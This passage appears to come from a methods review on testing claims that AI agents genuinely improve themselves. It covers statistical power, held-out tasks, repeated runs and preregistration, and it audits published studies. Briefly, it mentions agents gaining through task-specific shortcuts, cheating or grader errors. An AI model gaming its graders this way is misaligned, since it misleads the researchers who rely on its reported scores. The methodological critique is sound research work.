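and extends the version with the highest draw. The constant $\kappa$ controls how closely the draws follow the observed success rates.

Suppose one version has solved 30 of 60 tasks and has no descendants. Another has solved 20 of 60, but each of its three children has solved 40. The second version's clade has 140 successes in 240 attempts, or 58%. With $\kappa=1$, the second version gets the higher draw about 88% of the time, so the search usually extends it even though its own score is lower.

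As Zhou summarises the case for this measure, a system that knew the true clade metaproductivity of every version could, under certain assumptions, reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine. In practice the search has only estimates, which had a correlation of 0.778 with the values observed later. The estimates are accurate enough to help choose parents, but they leave about 40% of the variation unexplained.

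The measure reflects both the quality that descendants inherit and the quality that edits add, so a version can score high without writing good changes. If a version solves 70% of tasks and all its edits are useless but harmless, its descendants also solve 70%. Another version might solve 30% and produce children that solve 50%. The first version's clade scores higher, although only the second version's edits improved anything.

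Subtracting a version's own score from its descendants' average would better measure its ability to make improvements, but it would still not compare early and late versions fairly. Early versions have had more time to accumulate descendants, and late versions have fewer easy changes left to find. The direct test avoids both problems by starting each proposer from the same agent with the same budget.

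### Whether gains accumulate

Self-improvement can also mean that a second round of changes builds on the first. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) tested this on 22 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, comparing the optimizers GEPA, Meta Harness and RELAI-VCL. RELAI-VCL is a product of RELAI.ai, where all three researchers work.

In the first phase, each optimizer had 200 attempts to improve the same GPT-5.5 agent on 12 tasks. The team tested the resulting agent on those 12 tasks and on 10 new ones. In the second phase, each optimizer had another 200 attempts, starting from its own improved agent and using all 22 tasks. The team scored the final agent on the same 22 tasks. In each evaluation, the agent attempted every task twice. The "lifelong average" is the mean of three scores, one from the 12 tasks after the first phase and two from all 22 tasks, before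 and after the second phase.

RELAI-VCL had the highest average, at 76.4%, compared with 66.0% for GEPA, 64.6% for Meta Harness and 58.7% for the original agent. The table converts the percentages into successful attempts to make the size of the differences easier to see. The column for the 10 new tasks was calculated by subtraction, and its RELAI-VCL figure matches the 65% reported in the paper.

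| Agent | First 12 tasks (24 attempts) | 10 new tasks (20 attempts) | All 22 before second phase (44 attempts) | All 22 after second phase (44 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| GEPA | 17 | 7 | 24 | 32 |
| Meta Harness | 16 | 14 | 30 | 26 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 13 | 32 | 34 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that only RELAI-VCL both transferred well and continued to improve. In the second phase, it improved by two successful attempts out of 44, or 4.5 points. With the task and attempt variances assumed in the second section, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 7 points, and the test could reliably detect only gains of about 20 points or more. The improvement is therefore well within the noise. On the new tasks, Meta Harness had 14 successes, one more than RELAI-VCL.

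Another weakness of the lifelong average is that only about 15% of it comes from held-out results, which are the attempts at the 10 new tasks before the second phase. It also counts the results on the first 12 tasks twice, which favours an optimizer that did well on the tasks it was tuned on.

GEPA's edits are more useful than its scores for understanding why its gains did not transfer. Its prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first phase and 195 after the second, and much of the new text was lessons about particular tasks. RELAI-VCL rejects any candidate that improves on some tasks but does worse on tasks the agent could already do. Wang and colleagues suggest that this rule also filters out narrow shortcuts, which is plausible, but the optimizers differ in many other ways.

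The experiment tests whether each optimizer's changes compound, meaning that they accumulate rather than interfere with one another. It doesn't test whether the optimizer gets better at making improvements, because each optimizer was the same program in both phases. To find out whether the first phase made the agent easier to improve, the team would also need to run the second phase several times from the original agent, with the same tasks and budget.

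### Revisions during a search

In *Organon*, Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that revises its own methods while it works on a problem. The agent searches for programs that score well on a fixed evaluator. After each batch of attempts, it can change how it selects parent programs, which tools and memory it uses, how it instructs its helper agents, or how it decides on such revisions. For example, if the search keeps extending one successful line of programs with shrinking gains, the agent might write a tool that compares the lines and then change its selection rule to favour neglected ones. It keeps the candidates found so far and the record of earlier revisions when it makes these changes.

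Organon outperformed every competing search system on all ten algorithm-design tasks of ALE-Bench Lite. Its average score was 20.5% higher than that of EvoX, which evolves a narrower set of its own search rules. Ahmed and colleagues also report that the agent corrected or reversed some of its earlier revisions. The benchmark comparison covers the system as a whole, so it cannot show how much any single revision contributed.

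Comparing progress before and after a revision is a poor way to judge its effect. An agent tends to revise its methods when progress has stalled, and a stall is partly bad luck, so progress will often resume no matter what the agent changes. Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm of the 1990s, to which Ren and colleagues trace the idea of undoing self-modifications, has the same weakness. It uses backtracking to enforce a long-term acceleration of reward, but reward can also accelerate for reasons unrelated to the modifications.

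A better test would copy the whole search at the moment of a revision, then continue some copies with the change and some without it. Organon suits this test because it can remove a component without losing the candidates or the search history. The test would need several copies of each kind, and its result would apply only to that stage of that search.

### Claims about whole laboratories

AI companies also claim, on a much larger scale, that their models are speeding up the development of the next models. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. These figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so they carry the risks of model judges discussed earlier.

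Even a perfectly accurate rating would measure the share of work that a model leads, which is different from both the model's success rate and the speed of research. Suppose a model took over 26% of the work and finished it instantly, while everything else took as long as before. Research would then go about 1.35 times as fast, since

$$\frac{1}{1-0.26}\approx1.35.$$

The model's share of the work would be the same even if it only matched the speed of the people it replaced, in which case research would be no faster. The share could also rise because the company gave the model more of the work it could already do.

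A laboratory also changes more than its harnesses. It trains new models, buys computing power and hires people, and any of these can speed up its research. To attribute an acceleration to AI, the laboratory would need to estimate how fast it would have progressed without the models.

Whether such a process accelerates depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose each gain in research speed leads to another gain $r$ times as large. If $r$ is 0.5, all the later gains together only equal the first. If $r$ stays above 1, each gain is larger than the one before. A score on 60 coding tasks does not measure $r$, because it doesn't show how much a better agent speeds up research or how much the faster research improves the next agent.

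## What tests would justify a claim of genuine self-improvement?

Researchers use a rise in an agent's score to support at least five different claims. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, and the stronger claims generally take more resources to test.

| Claim | What to repeat | Comparison | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. This version scores higher on these tasks | Attempts at each task | Starting version, same tasks and grader | The lead disappears in fresh attempts |
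| 2. It is better on tasks of this kind | Attempts at many held-out tasks | Starting version, same held-out tasks | Little or no gain on the held-out tasks |
| 3. The method reliably produces better agents | Complete runs | Starting agent, or final agents from a rival method | New runs gain nothing on average, or often make the agent worse |
| 4. Self-modification caused the gain | Complete runs with and without self-modification | Same model, budget and feedback, but no lasting changes to the agent | The control gains as much |
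| 5. The agent has become a better improver | Complete searches by an early and a late proposer | Same starting agents, budget and new tasks | The late proposer's gain is no larger |

A test that fails to detect a gain does not refute any of these claims. Refuting a claimed gain of 5 points requires a confidence interval that lies entirely below 5.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng's survey of published studies, uses a similar list and points out that the claims are not nested. A method whose proposer never changes could produce a better agent in every run, which would make the third claim true and the fifth false.

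Chen, Zhu and Zheng also show why the fifth claim needs identical starting agents and not just equal starting scores. Suppose agents A and B both score zero, and any proposer can add 10 points to A and 80 to B. If the early proposer works on A and the late one on B, the late proposer will seem 70 points better, although the proposers are equally good.

### A worked design

Suppose a team has frozen its final version and wants to test the second claim. It runs the starting and final versions five times each on every one of 200 held-out tasks, for 2,000 attempts in all. With the variances assumed earlier, 0.02 between tasks and 0.18 between attempts, the standard error of the gain is about 1.7 points. The test can detect a true gain of 4.7 points with 80% power, and a measured gain of 3.3 points or more is statistically significant. If the measured gain is 1 point, the 95% interval runs from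 −2.3 to +4.3 points, which would rule out a claimed gain of 5 points but not a gain of 3.

This test costs about \$11,700 at the SWE-bench price of \$350 for 60 attempts, and less than \$170 at the Polyglot price of \$5 for 60.

The result applies to one final version, and as Zeng and colleagues found, another run of the same method could change the score by more than the typical margin between methods. If single-run scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, a team needs 11 runs of each method to detect a 5-point difference, according to the formula given earlier. Comparing one method with its starting agent takes about eight runs, provided the team measures the starting agent precisely.

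"Reliably" can also mean that nearly every run succeeds. If all 11 runs improve the agent, the 95% Wilson interval for the method's success rate is 74% to 100%. Two successes in two runs give an interval of 34% to 100%.

The choice of tasks adds further error, because all 22 final agents face the same 200 tasks, which may happen to suit one method. If the difference between the two methods varies from task to task with the same variance of 0.02, the team can detect only a difference of 5.5 points with 11 runs of each method. It needs 15 runs of each to detect a difference of 5 points.

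The fourth claim requires a matched-budget control, which needs another 11 runs if its results vary as much as the other methods' do. That brings the total to 33. The fifth claim requires 22 more complete searches, 11 by the early proposer and 11 by the late one. All 55 runs would cost about \$1.2 million at \$22,000 per run, the cost of the Darwin Gödel Machine, or \$440 at \$8 per run, the cost of ELITE with DeepSeek.

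### If only 60 tasks exist

If the team has only 60 tasks and the loop uses all of them for selection, there are no held-out tasks, and the team must drop the second claim. It can still test the first. With the same 2,000 attempts, each version can make about 17 fresh attempts at every task, enough to detect a gain of 3.8 points. The first, third and fourth claims then apply only to these 60 tasks, and the fifth needs new tasks.

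The team could instead use 30 tasks for selection and 30 for the final test. With five attempts per task, the final test would detect a gain of 12 points, and even with unlimited attempts it would not detect a gain smaller than about 7 points. This split makes sense only if the team expects a very large gain, and it makes selection noisier.

If possible, it is better to select changes using tasks from a different source or, as ELITE does, without scores, and to hold out all 60 tasks. The smallest detectable gain is then 8.6 points with five attempts per task and 5.1 points with unlimited attempts. The same limit applies to comparisons between methods, so under these assumptions no number of runs would give 80% power to detect a 5-point difference on 60 tasks of this kind.

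Writing new tasks is the only way past that limit. Ren and colleagues recommend tasks that are private or written after the model's training cutoff. Such tasks also reduce the risk that the model has memorized the answers.

### What to fix before the first run

Every choice a team makes after seeing the results gives it another chance to report a lucky result. A dated plan, written before the first run, should settle at least five choices.

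A team could report the success rate of one attempt, the success rate of five, the cost, the time taken or the number of steps. If it tests five independent measures at the 5% level and the agent has not changed, there is a 23% chance that at least one will appear to improve. The team should name one measure as primary or divide the 5% error rate among all five.

**The stopping rule** covers both the self-improvement loop and the evaluation. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* describes a system called DataFoundry that performed best after two rounds. After a third, its score on finance tasks fell from 66.1 to 58.3. A team that watches the test scores can always stop at a peak. Similarly, a team that adds runs in five equal batches and tests for significance after each raises its chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. Ren and colleagues recommend specifying the checkpoints,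 acceptance criteria and rules for early stopping.

Reporting whichever version scores highest on the final test brings back the winner's curse. *RSI-Forge* (2026), which turns research papers into environments for testing self-improvement, avoids this problem. It sampled 120 environments at random before any scores were examined. Each agent worked through three sessions per environment, and the primary outcome was the solution it submitted after the third. *RSI-Forge* separately tested every saved version on held-out data to check whether the agents had submitted their best work.

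The last version is often not the best. In the RSIBench-Data benchmark, 78% of the searches that continued past their best score ended on a lower one. A team may therefore prefer to report the version with the highest selection-set score. This rule is sound if the team sets it in advance and does not use the test tasks to choose the version.

The plan should specify the grader version, including the exact tests, time limits, judge model and judge prompt. If the team finds a fault later, it can regrade the saved outputs of both agent versions and report the scores before and after the repair. The team also needs to record any help from people. In one robotics study, researchers repaired the harness by hand about twice for every skill change that the loop accepted, and the robot still never completed its target task in 123 rounds.

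**Failed executions.** An attempt can fail because the agent's code crashes or because the testing system does. *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* warns that an unreliable sandbox or a timeout in the grader can look like a gain. Suppose 3% of each version's 1,000 attempts in the worked design fail for such reasons. If the team reruns only the candidate's failures and 60% of the reruns pass, the candidate gains 1.8 points, over half of what it needs for a significant result. A fair rule is to count crashes caused by the agent as failures and rerun attempts that crashed because of the testing system, with the same limit on reruns for both versions.

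It is not always easy to tell whether a failure comes from the agent or the benchmark. Hu's master's thesis, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026), examined 74 tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark that agents often failed. The audit found problems with the benchmark in all 74 tasks and evidence of a fault in the agent in only 35. Hu chose these tasks because agents failed them, so the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark may be much lower.

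### One edit tested with 48 seeds

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how thoroughly a team can test a single change. The agent, Qwen3.5-27B, carries out household tasks in ALFWorld and edits its own weights between work sessions, during periods called nights. Each night, it studies records of practice tasks, writes a small program that changes its weights, and compares the edited model with the current one on the same tasks and random seeds. It can then request one confirmation test on 256 practice tasks it has not used that night.

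The agent kept one edit over four nights. It had identified that about a third of its practice steps were wasted because its replies reached the 512-token limit before naming an action. The edit made such replies less common.

The researchers then tested the original and edited agents on held-out tasks, with 48 new seeds per task. They chose the tasks, the seeds and the test of completed tasks before running the evaluation. They chose four other measures before reading the data for them, and set a significance level for each of the five measures.

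| Measure | Original | Edited | Significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 41.6% | 45.2% | 0.01 |
| Completed within 40 steps | 36.5% | 40.0% | 0.005 |
| Steps without an action | 45.9% | 39.5% | 0.001 |
| Tokens per episode | 15,100 | 13,900 | 0.001 |
| Steps per episode | 38.5 | 37.2 | 0.005 |

All five improved, each with a p-value below 0.0001. Their significance levels add up to 0.022, so the chance of one or more false positives was at most 2.2%. The 95% interval for the gain in completed tasks, calculated with the task rather than the episode as the unit, is 1.9 to 5.2 points. The completion rate rose by 4.4 points in rooms where the agent had never practised.

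This is strong evidence for the first two claims, at least for ALFWorld tasks with this setup, but the experiment does not support the third. The 48 seeds repeat the evaluation of one edit, while the process that found the edit ran only once, over four consecutive nights. Even if we treat each night as a separate trial, one success in four gives a 95% interval of 5% to 70% for the chance that a night produces a useful edit.

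The fourth claim is partly supported. The two agents differed only in the edit, so the edit caused the gain. Extra compute at test time can't explain it, because the edited agent used about 8% fewer tokens per episode. But comparing it with the unchanged agent can't show that self-modification was a better use of the effort than a simpler remedy, such as a higher token limit, which might have had a similar effect. Zeng and colleagues raised ALFWorld scores by 29 points, with other models, just by letting the agent see more of its history.

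Fan and colleagues describe the result as multi-round, continual and recursive self-improvement. However, the gain lasted because the weights did not change after the second night. They also report that the edited agent's lead grows as it works, reaching 1.7 extra completions per task over 48 episodes, but this is a constant 3.6-point advantage added up over those episodes. The experiment did not compare how well early and late versions make improvements, so it provides no evidence for the fifth claim.

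### Ten runs of each variant

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) tested whether a short statement of values in an agent's instructions affects what it builds. Claude Opus 5 worked on six coding tasks, including packing circles, matching product records and playing the game 2048. For each task, it had 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes to improve a program called the solver. Only the code, tools and notes it saved carried over between sessions. The researchers repeated this whole process.

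Four variants used values from a psychological theory by Shalom Schwartz. "Openness", for example, told the agent to prefer bold changes to safe ones, and "conservation" was its opposite. Two controls used no values: one had no added text, and the other, a placebo, had irrelevant text of similar length. Each variant ran ten times on each task, for 360 runs. The primary statistic was the final solver's score on held-out data, averaged over the runs, so an earlier version that scored well by luck could not affect it.

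The table compares each variant with the no-values control over all six tasks. The effect size is the chance that a run with the variant beats a control run, minus the chance of the reverse.

| Variant | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.38 | below 0.001 |
| Enhancement | +0.08 | 0.653 |
| Placebo | −0.06 | 0.355 |
| Transcendence | −0.16 | 0.043 |
| Conservation | −0.27 | 0.003 |

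An effect of +0.38 means an openness run beats a control run about 69% of the time, ignoring ties. The results for openness and conservation remain significant after a correction for five comparisons, but the result for transcendence does not.

The results for individual tasks are less reliable. With ten runs of each variant, a test has 80% power only for differences of about 1.25 standard deviations or more. Six of the 30 comparisons with the control were significant at the 5% level, compared with the one or two expected by chance. One of the six was the placebo scoring worse than the control on 2048. Only transcendence's poor result on 2048 remains significant after correcting for all 30 comparisons.

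Liang and colleagues provide good evidence for a comparative form of the third claim, because the openness instruction led to better average results than no values across repeated runs. The pooled test treats runs as the unit of analysis, so this conclusion applies to new runs on the same six tasks. Openness beat the control on five of the six tasks, which would happen fairly often by chance if it had no general effect (two-sided $p=0.22$), so other tasks could give a different result. The held-out data also test whether each solver works on new cases of its own problem, as the second claim requires.

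The experiment was not designed to test the fourth claim. Every variant used the same loop, so the differences between them reflect the values statement, not self-modification. The agent's harness and instructions also stayed fixed while it improved the solver and tools. In a further experiment, Liang and colleagues let the agent revise its own values. The best-performing variants got worse and the worst got better, which gives little reason to think the agent could choose better values for itself. Liang and colleagues did not compare early and late improvers, so the fifth claim has no support here either.

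### How often studies run these tests

In a 2026 preprint, Arce audited the methods of 41 papers. Hu and Tang cite the audit as evidence that studies commonly omit controls needed for valid conclusions, but they do not list its criteria or counts.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* covers a larger group of papers, those up to 17 October 2026 whose title or abstract mentions "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. The table shows how many of the 90 studies that described their own systems this way reported the evidence needed for each claim.

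| Claim | Evidence | Studies reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Better on tasks of this kind | Test on tasks not used for any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| 3. Method works reliably | At least two complete runs, tested outside the loop | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| 4. Self-modification caused the gain | Comparison at a matched budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| 5. Better improver | Early and late improvers, same start and budget | 4 of the 26 making the claim (15%) |

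These figures may be too favourable. A language model did the first round of coding. In a random sample, it disagreed with an independent human coder on 177 items, and a third reader sided with the human on 174 of them. Among the 22 of these studies in the corrected sample, the share with a properly separate test fell to 45% and the share with repeated runs fell to 14%. The search also missed studies that do not use the phrase.

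Running the right kind of test doesn't guarantee a convincing result either. In MetaRSI, one of the four studies in the last row, the original improver added 4.9 points to a system and the updated improver added 7.2 to a copy of it. If each figure comes from one search and searches vary by 4 points, that difference could easily be due to chance. In STOP, another of the four, the later improver was better with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. A separate study, AIDE², ran two improvers three times each from the same starting point. They finished at 0.780 and 0.782, and AIDE² reports the result as inconclusive.

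Chen, Zhu and Zheng exclude *Hyperagents* from the last row of their count for established work because its transfer experiment transferred the task agent along with the meta agent. But the experiment in the previous section that transferred only the meta agent seems to meet their standard.

### The cost to exploratory work

A team that can do 22 runs could use them to try 22 ideas instead of testing one idea thoroughly. This is often the better choice early on, because most ideas fail and a mistake does little harm if a later test corrects it. Even noisy scores can help find promising ideas. Suppose one method out of ten is 5 points better than the other nine, which are equal, and single-run scores have a standard deviation of 4 points. After one run of each, the best method has a 42% chance of ranking first, compared with a 10% chance of picking it at random.

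A 42% chance is high enough for choosing what to try next but too low to support a published ranking. The team can try all ten methods once and then compare the winner with an established rival in 11 new runs of each. This takes 32 runs, compared with 110 for testing every method 11 times. The winner's first score should not count in the final comparison, because the team chose the winner for that score. If the 22 extra runs are too expensive, the team can publish its result as a finding about one run, as Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend.

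Some checks are cheap enough for exploratory work, starting with repeating the evaluation of the winning version. In the Athanor study, 19 of 23 winners scored higher in their first evaluation than they averaged in later ones. Giving the starting and final versions one fresh attempt each at 60 SWE-bench tasks would cost about \$700.

A test on 64 unused tasks, like the audit sets of Hu and Tang, would cost about \$750. Its typical error is about 6 points, so it can detect when a reported 20-point gain is really zero, but it cannot confirm a 5-point gain. Together, the two checks would add less than 7% to the cost of a \$22,000 run.

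Other checks take almost no extra work. A team can report how many candidates and runs it tried, including the ones it abandoned, and how many tasks each version solved that no other version did. It can also check some of the passing attempts for cheating or grading errors. For an agent with a memory, one extra run with the tasks in a different order may be the most useful, since shuffling the tasks lowered one WebArena score by more than 6 points.
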